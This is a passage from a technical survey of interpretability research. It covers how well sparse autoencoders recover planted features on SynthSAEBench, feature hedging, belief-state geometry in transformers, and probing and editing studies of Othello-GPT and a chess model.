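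At an L0 of 25, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these scores, where L1 is the classic design with a penalty on total strength:

| SAE design | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The best SAE F1 score, 0.88, is well below the 0.974 that supervised probes reach on the 4,096 most common features. The probes are trained with labels, but they are linear, so a simple readout of the activations can detect the features much better than these SAEs do.

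The ranking of the designs is less certain than the small differences between repeated runs suggest. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. They used their own training settings, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified Matryoshka training to revive inactive entries. Korznikov and colleagues also scored the SAEs by nearest-neighbour matching instead of MCC.

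**Precision, recall and L0.** The number of active SAE features (L0) limits both precision and recall. Suppose 25 of the planted features in an activation have their own dictionary entries. An SAE that activates 20 entries can detect at most 80% of them. One that activates 40 might detect all 25, but at least 15 of its active entries are then wrong, so its precision is at most 63%. This limit helps explain why a higher L0 improves recall but lowers precision. No L0 in the benchmark gives near-perfect scores on both.

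The best L0 for detection can also be lower than the true number of features. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are present on average, but BatchTopK has an F1 of 0.82 at an L0 of 20 and only 0.73 at 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption, which lets a single active entry represent two planted features. The SAE then needs fewer than 25 active entries, and the extra ones it must still activate often reflect interference. BatchTopK's MCC hardly changes between the two settings (0.75 and 0.76), so checking only the directions would not reveal the difference.

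**Matching Pursuit** reconstructs activations best but has the worst F1. In place of an encoder matrix, it repeatedly picks the dictionary direction with the largest projection on what remains of the activation and subtracts that direction's contribution, stopping after $k$ selections. Once the strong features are gone, much of the remainder comes from planted features that have no entry in the dictionary. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, one of them will always lie partly along the remainder, and selecting it reduces the reconstruction error whether or not the feature it represents is present.

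Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by varying the number of dimensions between 1,536 and 256 while keeping all 16,384 features. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between feature directions. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more because it used the overlap to improve its reconstruction, but its F1 and MCC fell.

This seems to conflict with the success of ConSDL, which also searches for the best combination for each activation. The size of the dictionary probably explains the difference. A careful search can find the true combination when the dictionary is large enough for every planted feature, but when three quarters of the features have no entry, the same search can use wrong features to approximate the missing ones. Nobody has tested this directly by running ConSDL with a dictionary that is much too small.

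Newer encoders have since matched the probes. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), by one of the benchmark's creators, describes giving the task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional human input. Bussmann, who helped invent the Matryoshka design, reported 0.989 from a separate group of Claude agents. Their method checks, for each active SAE feature, whether removing it would make the reconstruction worse. This check accounts for the other active features, which a linear probe for one feature can't do, and that may be why the method outscored the probes.

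So 0.88 was the limit for particular SAE designs, not for SAEs in general. But the post's author suspects that many of the gains come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model and plans to test the new methods on variants with other correlations and frequencies.

### Feature hedging

Some of the wrong directions minimize the training loss. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with two planted features, "dog" and "golden retriever", and an SAE with a single entry. The features have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Only "dog" is present in 30% of activations, both are present in 10%, and neither is present in the remaining 60%. The ideal entry would point along "dog" and ignore "golden retriever".

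Let the entry have length one and lie at an angle $\theta$ from "dog" towards "golden retriever", and suppose that the SAE uses this same direction to read activations and to rebuild them. The squared error is then $\sin^2\theta$ when only "dog" is present and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are. The average over all activations is

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is smallest at $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or about 17 degrees.

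| Direction of the entry | Error, "dog" only | Error, both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 17° towards "golden retriever" | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The tilted entry represents every dog slightly inaccurately, but it reduces the error on retrievers so much that the average error falls by 30%. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". Swapping the two probabilities, so that most dogs are retrievers, makes the best angle about 40 degrees, which puts the entry almost halfway between the two features.

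A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example, because retrievers never appear without "dog" and so the tilt doesn't make the entry active more often. If the second feature sometimes appears alone, the tilt does cause extra activity, and a strong enough penalty can prevent the tilt. When the two features appear together less often than chance, the entry acquires a *negative* amount of the second one, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. The entry stayed free of the second feature only when the two were independent, and even then the SAE's constant offset included the missing feature at its average strength.

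Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, and absorption gets worse as it grows. Adding a second entry for "golden retriever" would end the hedging but make absorption possible. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their first entries have to reconstruct the input alone, which a "dog" entry that stayed off for retrievers would do badly. But those first entries form a very small SAE, so they hedge more. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, Chanin and colleagues found a weighting of the two objectives at which the errors almost cancelled. They also showed that a single weighting can't always do this for every feature.

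A similar problem arises when the dictionary is large enough but L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present in each activation. The features were all at right angles to each other, so there was no superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE directly from the planted directions, restricted it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with one trained at the same L0. The SAE built from the planted directions had a squared error of 4.88. The trained SAE mixed features together but had a lower error of 2.73. When too few entries can be active, entries give a better reconstruction if they also include parts of the features that usually occur with their own.

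They also prove that the planted dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is below the true value. Training that starts from the planted dictionary moves away from it, as happened in a smaller, five-feature example when L0 was 1.8 instead of 2. At the correct L0, training recovered the planted features exactly. The usual way to compare SAEs, by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, would therefore rank the correct dictionary below a wrong one whenever L0 is too low.

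Correct settings don't guarantee recovery, since three of the four designs Korznikov and colleagues tested failed even at the true L0. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on nested features, and none achieved complete recovery. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the median similarity of the best matches was between 0.5 and 0.7, and about ten times as many SAE features were active as there should have been. Those runs cover only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so the others could give different results.

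The scale of the coordinates also affects recovery, because squared error gives more weight to directions in which the activations are stretched. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) planted 16 features in eight dimensions and trained SAEs on the original activations or on versions stretched by up to 100 times more in some directions than in others. Stretching loses no information, since it can be undone exactly, but average similarity to the planted features was 0.84 in the original coordinates and about 0.5 in the stretched ones. Unlike in a synthetic test, nobody knows which coordinates are the original ones for a trained network.

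### What a small dictionary can recover

An SAE with 4,096 entries can recover at most a quarter of this benchmark's 16,384 planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead want every entry to be a clean copy of a different planted feature, which would give an MCC of 1.

Ordinary training is unlikely to reach an MCC of 1 because, as with hedging, minimising the error can mix features that occur together. In the discussion of *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the author reports training a 4,096-entry decoder on the *true* activity of the planted features, which ruled out encoder mistakes. Its MCC was still only about 0.87. In the dog example, if an entry is active exactly when "dog" is present, the direction that minimises the error is the average of those activations, which is "dog" plus a quarter of "golden retriever". Its similarity to "dog" is 0.97, but in the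 benchmark each entry can pick up parts of many missing features at once. The Matryoshka score of 0.79 looks considerably better against a practical ceiling of 0.87 than against 1.

The tilt does not limit F1 in this way, because the tilted entry is still active for every dog and for nothing else. This is why F1 on the benchmark could rise to 0.989 with a dictionary whose directions cannot all be right. The tilt does not affect detection of dogs, but subtracting the entry from an activation to remove "dog" will also remove part of "golden retriever".

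One could instead require a small dictionary to recover the most important features. In purely synthetic activations, no later computation depends on the features, so a feature can be important only by being frequent or strong. By that standard, an SAE that finds the common features and ignores the long tail performs well. The same choice might not be acceptable in a trained network, where a rare feature could control an important output.

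Korznikov et al. and Choi et al. avoid the problem by making the dictionary as long as the planted list, so a shortage of entries can't explain an SAE's failure. But on SynthSAEBench, a low MCC reflects both the faults of the particular SAE and the errors that any dictionary of that size would make if it minimised squared error. The 0.87 decoder gives a rough idea of the size of the second kind of error.

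## Whether a model represents the known state of its world

Purely synthetic activations come from a formula rather than a network. A more realistic test is to train a network on data from a small artificial world, such as a random process or a board game, and then look for the state of that world in the network's activations. The experimenter knows this state exactly but doesn't know the network's own features.

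### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict the tokens of two such processes. One, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with 90% probability and moves to each of the other two with 5% probability. It then emits the new state's token (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with 85% probability and each of the other two tokens with 7.5% probability.

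Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the hidden state. The most that an ideal observer can have is a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state and the next token is $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

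Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state and sees an A. The belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is a B, the update goes like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after "A" | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
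| Belief after "AB" (divided by the sum, 0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The B makes state 2 the most likely, but the earlier A still counts in favour of state 1 because the process rarely changes state. After "BA" the first two probabilities would be swapped, so a network that only counted letters could not compute the belief state.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues took every possible input of up to ten tokens, calculated its belief state, and used linear regression to predict that belief state from the 64 numbers in the network's final activation. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. The fit improved over the course of training and held up on the 80% of inputs that the regression had not used.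 When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

The second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a network has to keep it to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. The network's activations kept these states distinct, although predicting the next token alone doesn't require it. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. However, the regression worked only when it received the activations of all layers together, so a tester who examined one layer at a time would have concluded that the belief states were missing.

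A search for linear representations can fail. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. They did not test whether their trained networks use the belief states to make predictions.

### When the hidden state is the wrong variable

Belief states in a simple process may be easy to read from almost any network. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens, at three levels of difficulty that differed only in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. Linear probes explained 92.5% of the variance in the belief states at the easy level, 84.9% at the medium level and 77.7% at the hard level. But probes on untrained transformers did about as well, and a probe given only the last four tokens did better than either,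 by a wide margin at the medium and hard levels. An accurate probe is therefore poor evidence here that training produced the representation. The evidence from Mess3 is stronger on this point because the fit improved during training.

The benchmark's main test is stricter. It sorts a network's activations into four clusters, matches each cluster to a hidden state, and counts how often one cluster follows another. These counts give an estimate of the process's transition probabilities. The scores below are KL divergences from the true probabilities, which are zero for a perfect match:

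| Difficulty | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Only the medium level showed a clear benefit from training. In interventions at the easy and medium levels, replacing an activation with the average of the right cluster moved the output towards the tokens that the matching hidden state emits, but using the average of a wrong cluster did not. At the hard level, the right and wrong clusters had almost the same effect.

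Every network, including those at the hard level, came close to the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. At the hard level, even an ideal observer would name the correct hidden state only 38% of the time. The process has four states, but the tokens contain too little information to tell them apart, so a network can predict well without sorting its activations into four groups. A tester who knew only that the clustering had failed might blame the network, but the mistake was to look for the hidden state instead of the belief state.

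### A board from a list of moves

In a board game without hidden information, the moves so far determine the board exactly, so an observer's belief state reduces to the board itself, as Shai and colleagues point out. Othello is the standard example. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a network can't determine who owns it just from who placed it.

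In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations on lists of Othello moves alone. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network had no information about which squares are neighbours. One version of this model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version without the games that began with one particular opening move. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%.

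They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

The researchers edited this information to check whether the network used it. They picked a square, chose new contents for it, and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new contents. Because later layers can restore the original board from information in earlier ones, they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the moves wrongly included or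 left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged.

A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The average was 0.06 errors with an edit and 2.59 without one. Memorised sequences of legal moves can't easily explain this result, so the network must be computing legal moves from something that functions like a board.

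### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity. It probed the same network for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes for these labels were slightly more accurate than the nonlinear probes for colour had been.

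The reason is easy to see if one imagines a direction in the activations that has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | +1 | −1 |
| White disc | −1 | +1 |

The average value is zero for black discs and zero for white discs, so the direction by itself contains no information about colour. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the direction with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because the turn reverses the meaning of the direction, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found therefore came from converting the network's representation into disc colours.

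Even the accuracy of the linear colour probes fits this account. Nanda and colleagues give 75% as the best result. The network represents empty squares linearly, and a square is empty about 53% of the time, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

The new coding also made editing simpler. Instead of using gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activation at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11. They also found a linear variable that nobody had looked for, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting its direction for one flipped disc reduced errors, measured against the board without that flip, from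 1.69 to 0.49.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a variable, because the tester may have defined the variable in different terms than the network uses. A spectator would naturally describe the pieces as black and white, but a network that has to predict both players' moves can apply the same rule to either player if it represents the pieces as "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting preconceptions onto the network, and add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the tester's terms. A neuron that tracked the square of the distance between two objects would be a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

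If testers can keep redefining the variable until a probe succeeds, some of their successes will be due to luck. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is convincing because adding the directions to the model's activations also changed the predicted moves in the expected way, which would not happen if the labels had fit only by luck.

### Same board, different continuations

If a network's predictions depend only on the board, it should allow the same continuations after two different games that reach the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test that needs no access to activations.

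"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that checking whether the next move is legal is too easy a test. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its choice is legal more than 99% of the time because columns are hardly ever full. Two boards may differ in ways that affect the legal moves only many turns later, so a proper test has to look at long continuations.

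The *compression* test takes two games that lead to the same board and samples 30 continuations from the model after the first game, using only moves to which the model gives a probability above 1%. The model passes if it also gives every one of these moves a probability above 1% after the second game. The *distinction* test takes two different boards and checks whether the model separates the continuations that are legal on only one of them. Vafa and colleagues applied both to Othello-GPT and to a second model that Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games:

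| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The championship model scored zero partly because the test is strict. A single move below the threshold in any of the 30 continuations counts as failure. The model also learned to predict what strong players do, and a good predictor might use the opening to guess a player's style, even when different openings lead to the same board.

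Vafa and colleagues ran a second experiment that does not have this weakness. They had each model play whole games but replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. With no replacements, both models always produced legal games. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves, 97% of the games by the model trained on random play stayed legal to the end, compared with 5% of those by the championship model. The championship model evidently cannot keep track of the board in unfamiliar games.

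The two models differ in both the amount and kind of training data, since the championship collection contained only about 140,000 games. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of human strategy from the effect of fewer examples. It still shows that a result about "Othello-GPT" depends on which Othello-GPT the tester used. The well-known successes of linear probing and editing by vector addition come from the model that passed, which was trained on random games.

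Probe accuracy gave some indication of the difference. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had an error rate of 9.4% on the championship model. On a board of 64 squares, that is about six wrong squares, enough to change which moves are legal.

### A bag of heuristics

Another challenge concerns how the network works out the state of the board. In a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues traced individual neurons in the model trained on random games. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one of these neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. It implements the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. Other neurons, in the middle and later layers, detect patterns that make a particular move legal.

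The network seems to have many local rules for trapping discs, each for a few squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it everywhere on the board. These local rules can fail in unusual positions, and the rule just described doesn't check the colours of the discs on B4 and C4. But the rule's result is an update to the board. "Heuristics" and "world model" therefore aren't strict alternatives, because the network may use its local rules to compute a representation of the board.

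Some predictions seem to bypass the complete board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read every square correctly and the earliest at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, a simpler calculation may be enough. But the network apparently still uses the board alongside these shortcuts, because editing the board in the second half of the game changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit.

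In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network relies on the Othello board when it learns a new task. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a small sample of labelled games, and repeated this with many random labellings. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to different games with the same board, and should not systematically give matching labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer first trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first criterion and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other types of network scored higher on the first criterion after learning Othello, but lower on the second.

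The trained networks were more likely to treat two boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that these networks recover enough of the board to find the next move, citing the work on heuristics in support.

Unlike probing and editing, this experiment tests which information the network most readily generalises from when it is trained further on a few examples. An activation can contain a complete board alongside information about recent moves and legal moves, and the further training may rely on any of these. Poor scores show that the network does not generalise most readily from the board, but the board may still be present, and the original network may still have used it to predict moves.

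### How much of the network follows rules?

Singh and colleagues tried to measure how far local rules explain the model trained on random games. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to predict the neuron's activity from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The remaining neurons may follow longer rules, or may not follow rules about the board.

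The researchers then tested whether the rules describe what the neurons do. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs, for example, or because of a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one such pattern and measured the effect on the move's probability. Outside the centre of the board, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when the move depended on that pattern, and in 8% when it depended on a different one. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns. But in about two thirds of the cases where the move depended on the pattern, it kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network has other ways to find it.

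These results support describing the model as a collection of rules, and they also support the claim that it represents the board. The questions in the trees are about "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the best-explained neurons are in the late layers that turn the board into legal moves.

### Squares that do not matter yet

A square far from the current play may have no effect on which moves are legal. A network that learned only what it needed to predict the next move would not represent that square, and its activations would be the same for any two boards with the same legal moves. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a transformer on random games and compared probes for squares that were relevant and irrelevant to the next move. The probes were less accurate on irrelevant squares, and the gap grew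 in deeper layers, but they still did better than chance.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by dividing the training signal into three parts. The first comes from the error on the next move and rewards the network only for representing squares relevant to that move. The second comes from errors on later moves, because the network can use earlier activations to predict them. The third is a side effect of using the same weights at every position, so a mechanism that computes a square's state when it is relevant also runs when it isn't.

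Researchers retrained the network from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and measured at each step how far each part of the training signal moved the weights towards the final representation of a square. For squares irrelevant to the next move, the next move's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while later moves and shared weights both contributed positively. This explains much of the disagreement. The networks that Vafa and colleagues studied in 2025 favoured a board's legal moves over the board itself because relevant squares receive an extra training signal. The networks still represent the rest of the board, but less accurately.

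Other recent work adds less decisive evidence. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. Their results are good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one architecture, but they don't answer critics of the hypothesis, who don't dispute that the board can be decoded. *MetaOthello* (2026), by Chawla, Hall and Lovato, examines the question in transformers with multiple world models.

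In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied how a model represents the rules of the game. They sorted illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal only for the other player. The model trained on random games rarely produces any of them, although their total probability rises to about 7% near the end of a game. Linear probes on its activations separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished the three kinds of violation. This is not very surprising, because the network assigns high probabilities to legal moves and low ones to illegal moves, so its later activations have to contain that distinction in a form that is easy to read.

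Their other detector uses no labels. It measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next, relative to the usual distance in 2,000 legal games, and compares the four turns before a move with the four that start with it. After an illegal move, the activation tends to move less than usual. The detector's AUC was about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.75 when Cao and colleagues applied it to the features of the best of eight SAEs. It worked better for moves that trap no discs (0.76) than for moves on occupied squares (0.60). The scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, and the researchers did not test whether the change in distance affects the network's later predictions.

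### What a probe leaves out

A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix and ignores every direction that the matrix sends to zero. Two games that reach the same board can therefore produce the same output from a perfect probe even if their activations differ in all the ignored directions. Later layers can use those differences, so a model can fail a compression test even when the probe is accurate.

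In the clearest case, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and the model's next turn was almost always possible. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model accepted the same continuations only half the time, so its predictions depended on more than the current intersection and destination.

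An editing test changes what the probe reads and checks that the predictions change with it, which can show that the network uses the state. A compression test compares different sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the predictions stay the same, which can show that irrelevant history doesn't affect them. The Othello model trained on random games does well on both tests, which is better evidence that it represents the board than any probe accuracy. Neither test shows whether the network computes the board by one general rule or by hundreds of local ones.

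That model is therefore reasonable for testing an SAE. If the SAE's dictionary has no features for the contents of the squares, the reason can't be that the network doesn't represent the board. But the tester should score the dictionary against "mine" and "yours", and the contents of irrelevant squares may be hard to find for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

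## How much of a known state appears in a learned dictionary

Linear probes can recover the board from the Othello and chess models' activations because researchers train the probes on labelled boards. An SAE gets no labels, so it can reconstruct the same activations without learning a feature for any particular square. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much of the board their SAEs captured. The result depends heavily on whether a single feature must identify a piece on a square or several features can do so together.

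### The models and the list of properties

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on two networks with the same architecture. One is the Othello-GPT trained on random games. The other was trained on 16 million human chess games, and 99.8% of its moves are legal. For each game, they trained more than 500 SAEs on activations from the sixth layer, varying the design and sparsity penalty. The dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 entries.

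The known variables are board-state properties, which are functions that take a board and return 1 or 0. Chess has 768 properties that each describe a particular piece on a particular square, such as "a white knight is on f3". Othello has 128, because each of the 64 squares can hold the player's own disc or the opponent's. For chess, the researchers added strategic properties, chosen from their knowledge of the game and from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. These include whether the player to move is in check, whether there is a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing its king), and which squares the opponent threatens. They added no strategic properties for Othello, since a model trained on random moves has no strategy to represent.

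Two choices about the data affect the scores. The researchers took activations only where White is about to move, so that "mine" always means White. They also ignored empty squares and chess pieces still on their starting squares. Early in a game, a network can predict where most pieces are from its position in the text alone. An SAE trained on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, reconstructed the board with a score of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they did not.

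### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both scores treat SAE feature $i$ as an on-off detector $\phi_{i,t}$, which is on when the feature's strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

Coverage takes the best single detector for each property $g$ in the list $G$ and averages the F1 scores:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Board reconstruction uses the whole dictionary at once. On 1,000 training games, the tester labels each feature with every property that is true at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. A feature can have several labels or none. On 1,000 other games, the tester predicts that a property is true whenever any feature with that label is on. This gives a predicted board $\hat{b}(a)$ for each test position, and the score is its average F1 against the true board $b(a)$:

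$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{a \in T} F_1\big(\hat{b}(a);\, b(a)\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of test positions. The tester tries several thresholds and reports the best result.

A toy board with two properties shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose one dictionary contains features A, B and C, and another contains D and E:

| Knight on f3 | Pawn on e4 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
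| yes | yes | on | – | – | on | on |
| yes | yes | on | – | – | on | on |
| yes | no | – | on | – | on | on |
| yes | no | – | on | – | on | – |
| no | yes | – | – | on | on | on |
| no | yes | – | – | on | – | on |

Detector A detects the knight and pawn together, B detects the knight without the pawn, and C detects the pawn without the knight. The best single detector for the knight finds two of its four appearances with no false positives, so its F1 is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67. The best F1 for the pawn is also 0.67, so coverage is 0.67. But A gets both labels, B gets "knight" and C gets "pawn", and together they reconstruct all six boards.

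New games can still reveal errors. Suppose the features predict the board correctly in two of three test positions. In the third, both pieces are present but only feature B is on, so the predicted board has the knight but not the pawn. The F1 for that position is 0.67, and the reconstruction score is (1 + 1 + 0.67)/3 = 0.89.

D and E have the opposite problem. Each is on for all four appearances of its piece, but also once when the piece is absent. Both have an F1 of 8/9, so coverage is 0.89. But their precision is only 0.80, so neither feature gets a label and the reconstruction score is zero.

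### What the dictionaries contained

These are the best scores Karvonen and colleagues obtained for the positions of pieces and discs:

| Score | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

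(An appendix to the paper gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the chess SAEs without explaining the difference.)

The untrained networks have the same architecture but random weights, so their low scores show that the SAEs found board information the networks had learned in training. The probes show that the SAE features capture this information less completely than the activations do. The reconstruction score may understate what the features contain, though, because the labelling rule discards a feature with a precision of 0.94 and does not count what several imprecise features might indicate together.

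Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features detect arrangements of pieces, as A does on the toy board. Karvonen's *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes one of these, feature 172. When it is on at all, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop is on g4 79% of the time. Above half of the feature's maximum strength, the bishop's figure rises to 98%, which is high enough for a second label. Karvonen chose the precision rule partly because research on human players found that experts remember realistic positions very well but not random ones, which suggests that they store patterns rather than single squares.

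The published Othello coverage score of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao and colleagues, who reused the scoring code, point out that it leaves out the 64 "empty" properties but still divides by all 192, so a perfect dictionary would score 0.667. If the published score has the same fault, the average over the 128 scored properties is 0.78. The same correction raises the untrained network's score from 0.27 to about 0.41. That is close to the F1 of about 0.4 that an always-on feature would get, since a player's own discs cover about a quarter of the board on average.

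Reconstruction scores also depend heavily on the design of the SAE. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello-GPT, choosing SAEs with between 184 and 260 active features, and the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A low score from one SAE is therefore weak evidence about SAEs in general. A tester may not even need an SAE to find some of this information. Karvonen reports that the network's own neurons scored surprisingly well on the same measures for Othello, although SAEs scored better.

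The scores also differed between SAEs that looked alike by the usual measures. Dictionaries with 8,192 entries scored higher than those with 4,096, even though both sizes preserved the network's predictions equally well at a given L0. The researchers also developed a training method called p-annealing, which replaces the penalty on total strength with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. As $p$ falls, the penalty becomes more like a count of active features. P-annealing gave better coverage than the standard penalty and matched the coverage of an SAE design that takes more compute to train.

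### Checks, pins and forks

Results for the strategic properties vary widely. For a single property, coverage is just the F1 of the best feature:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
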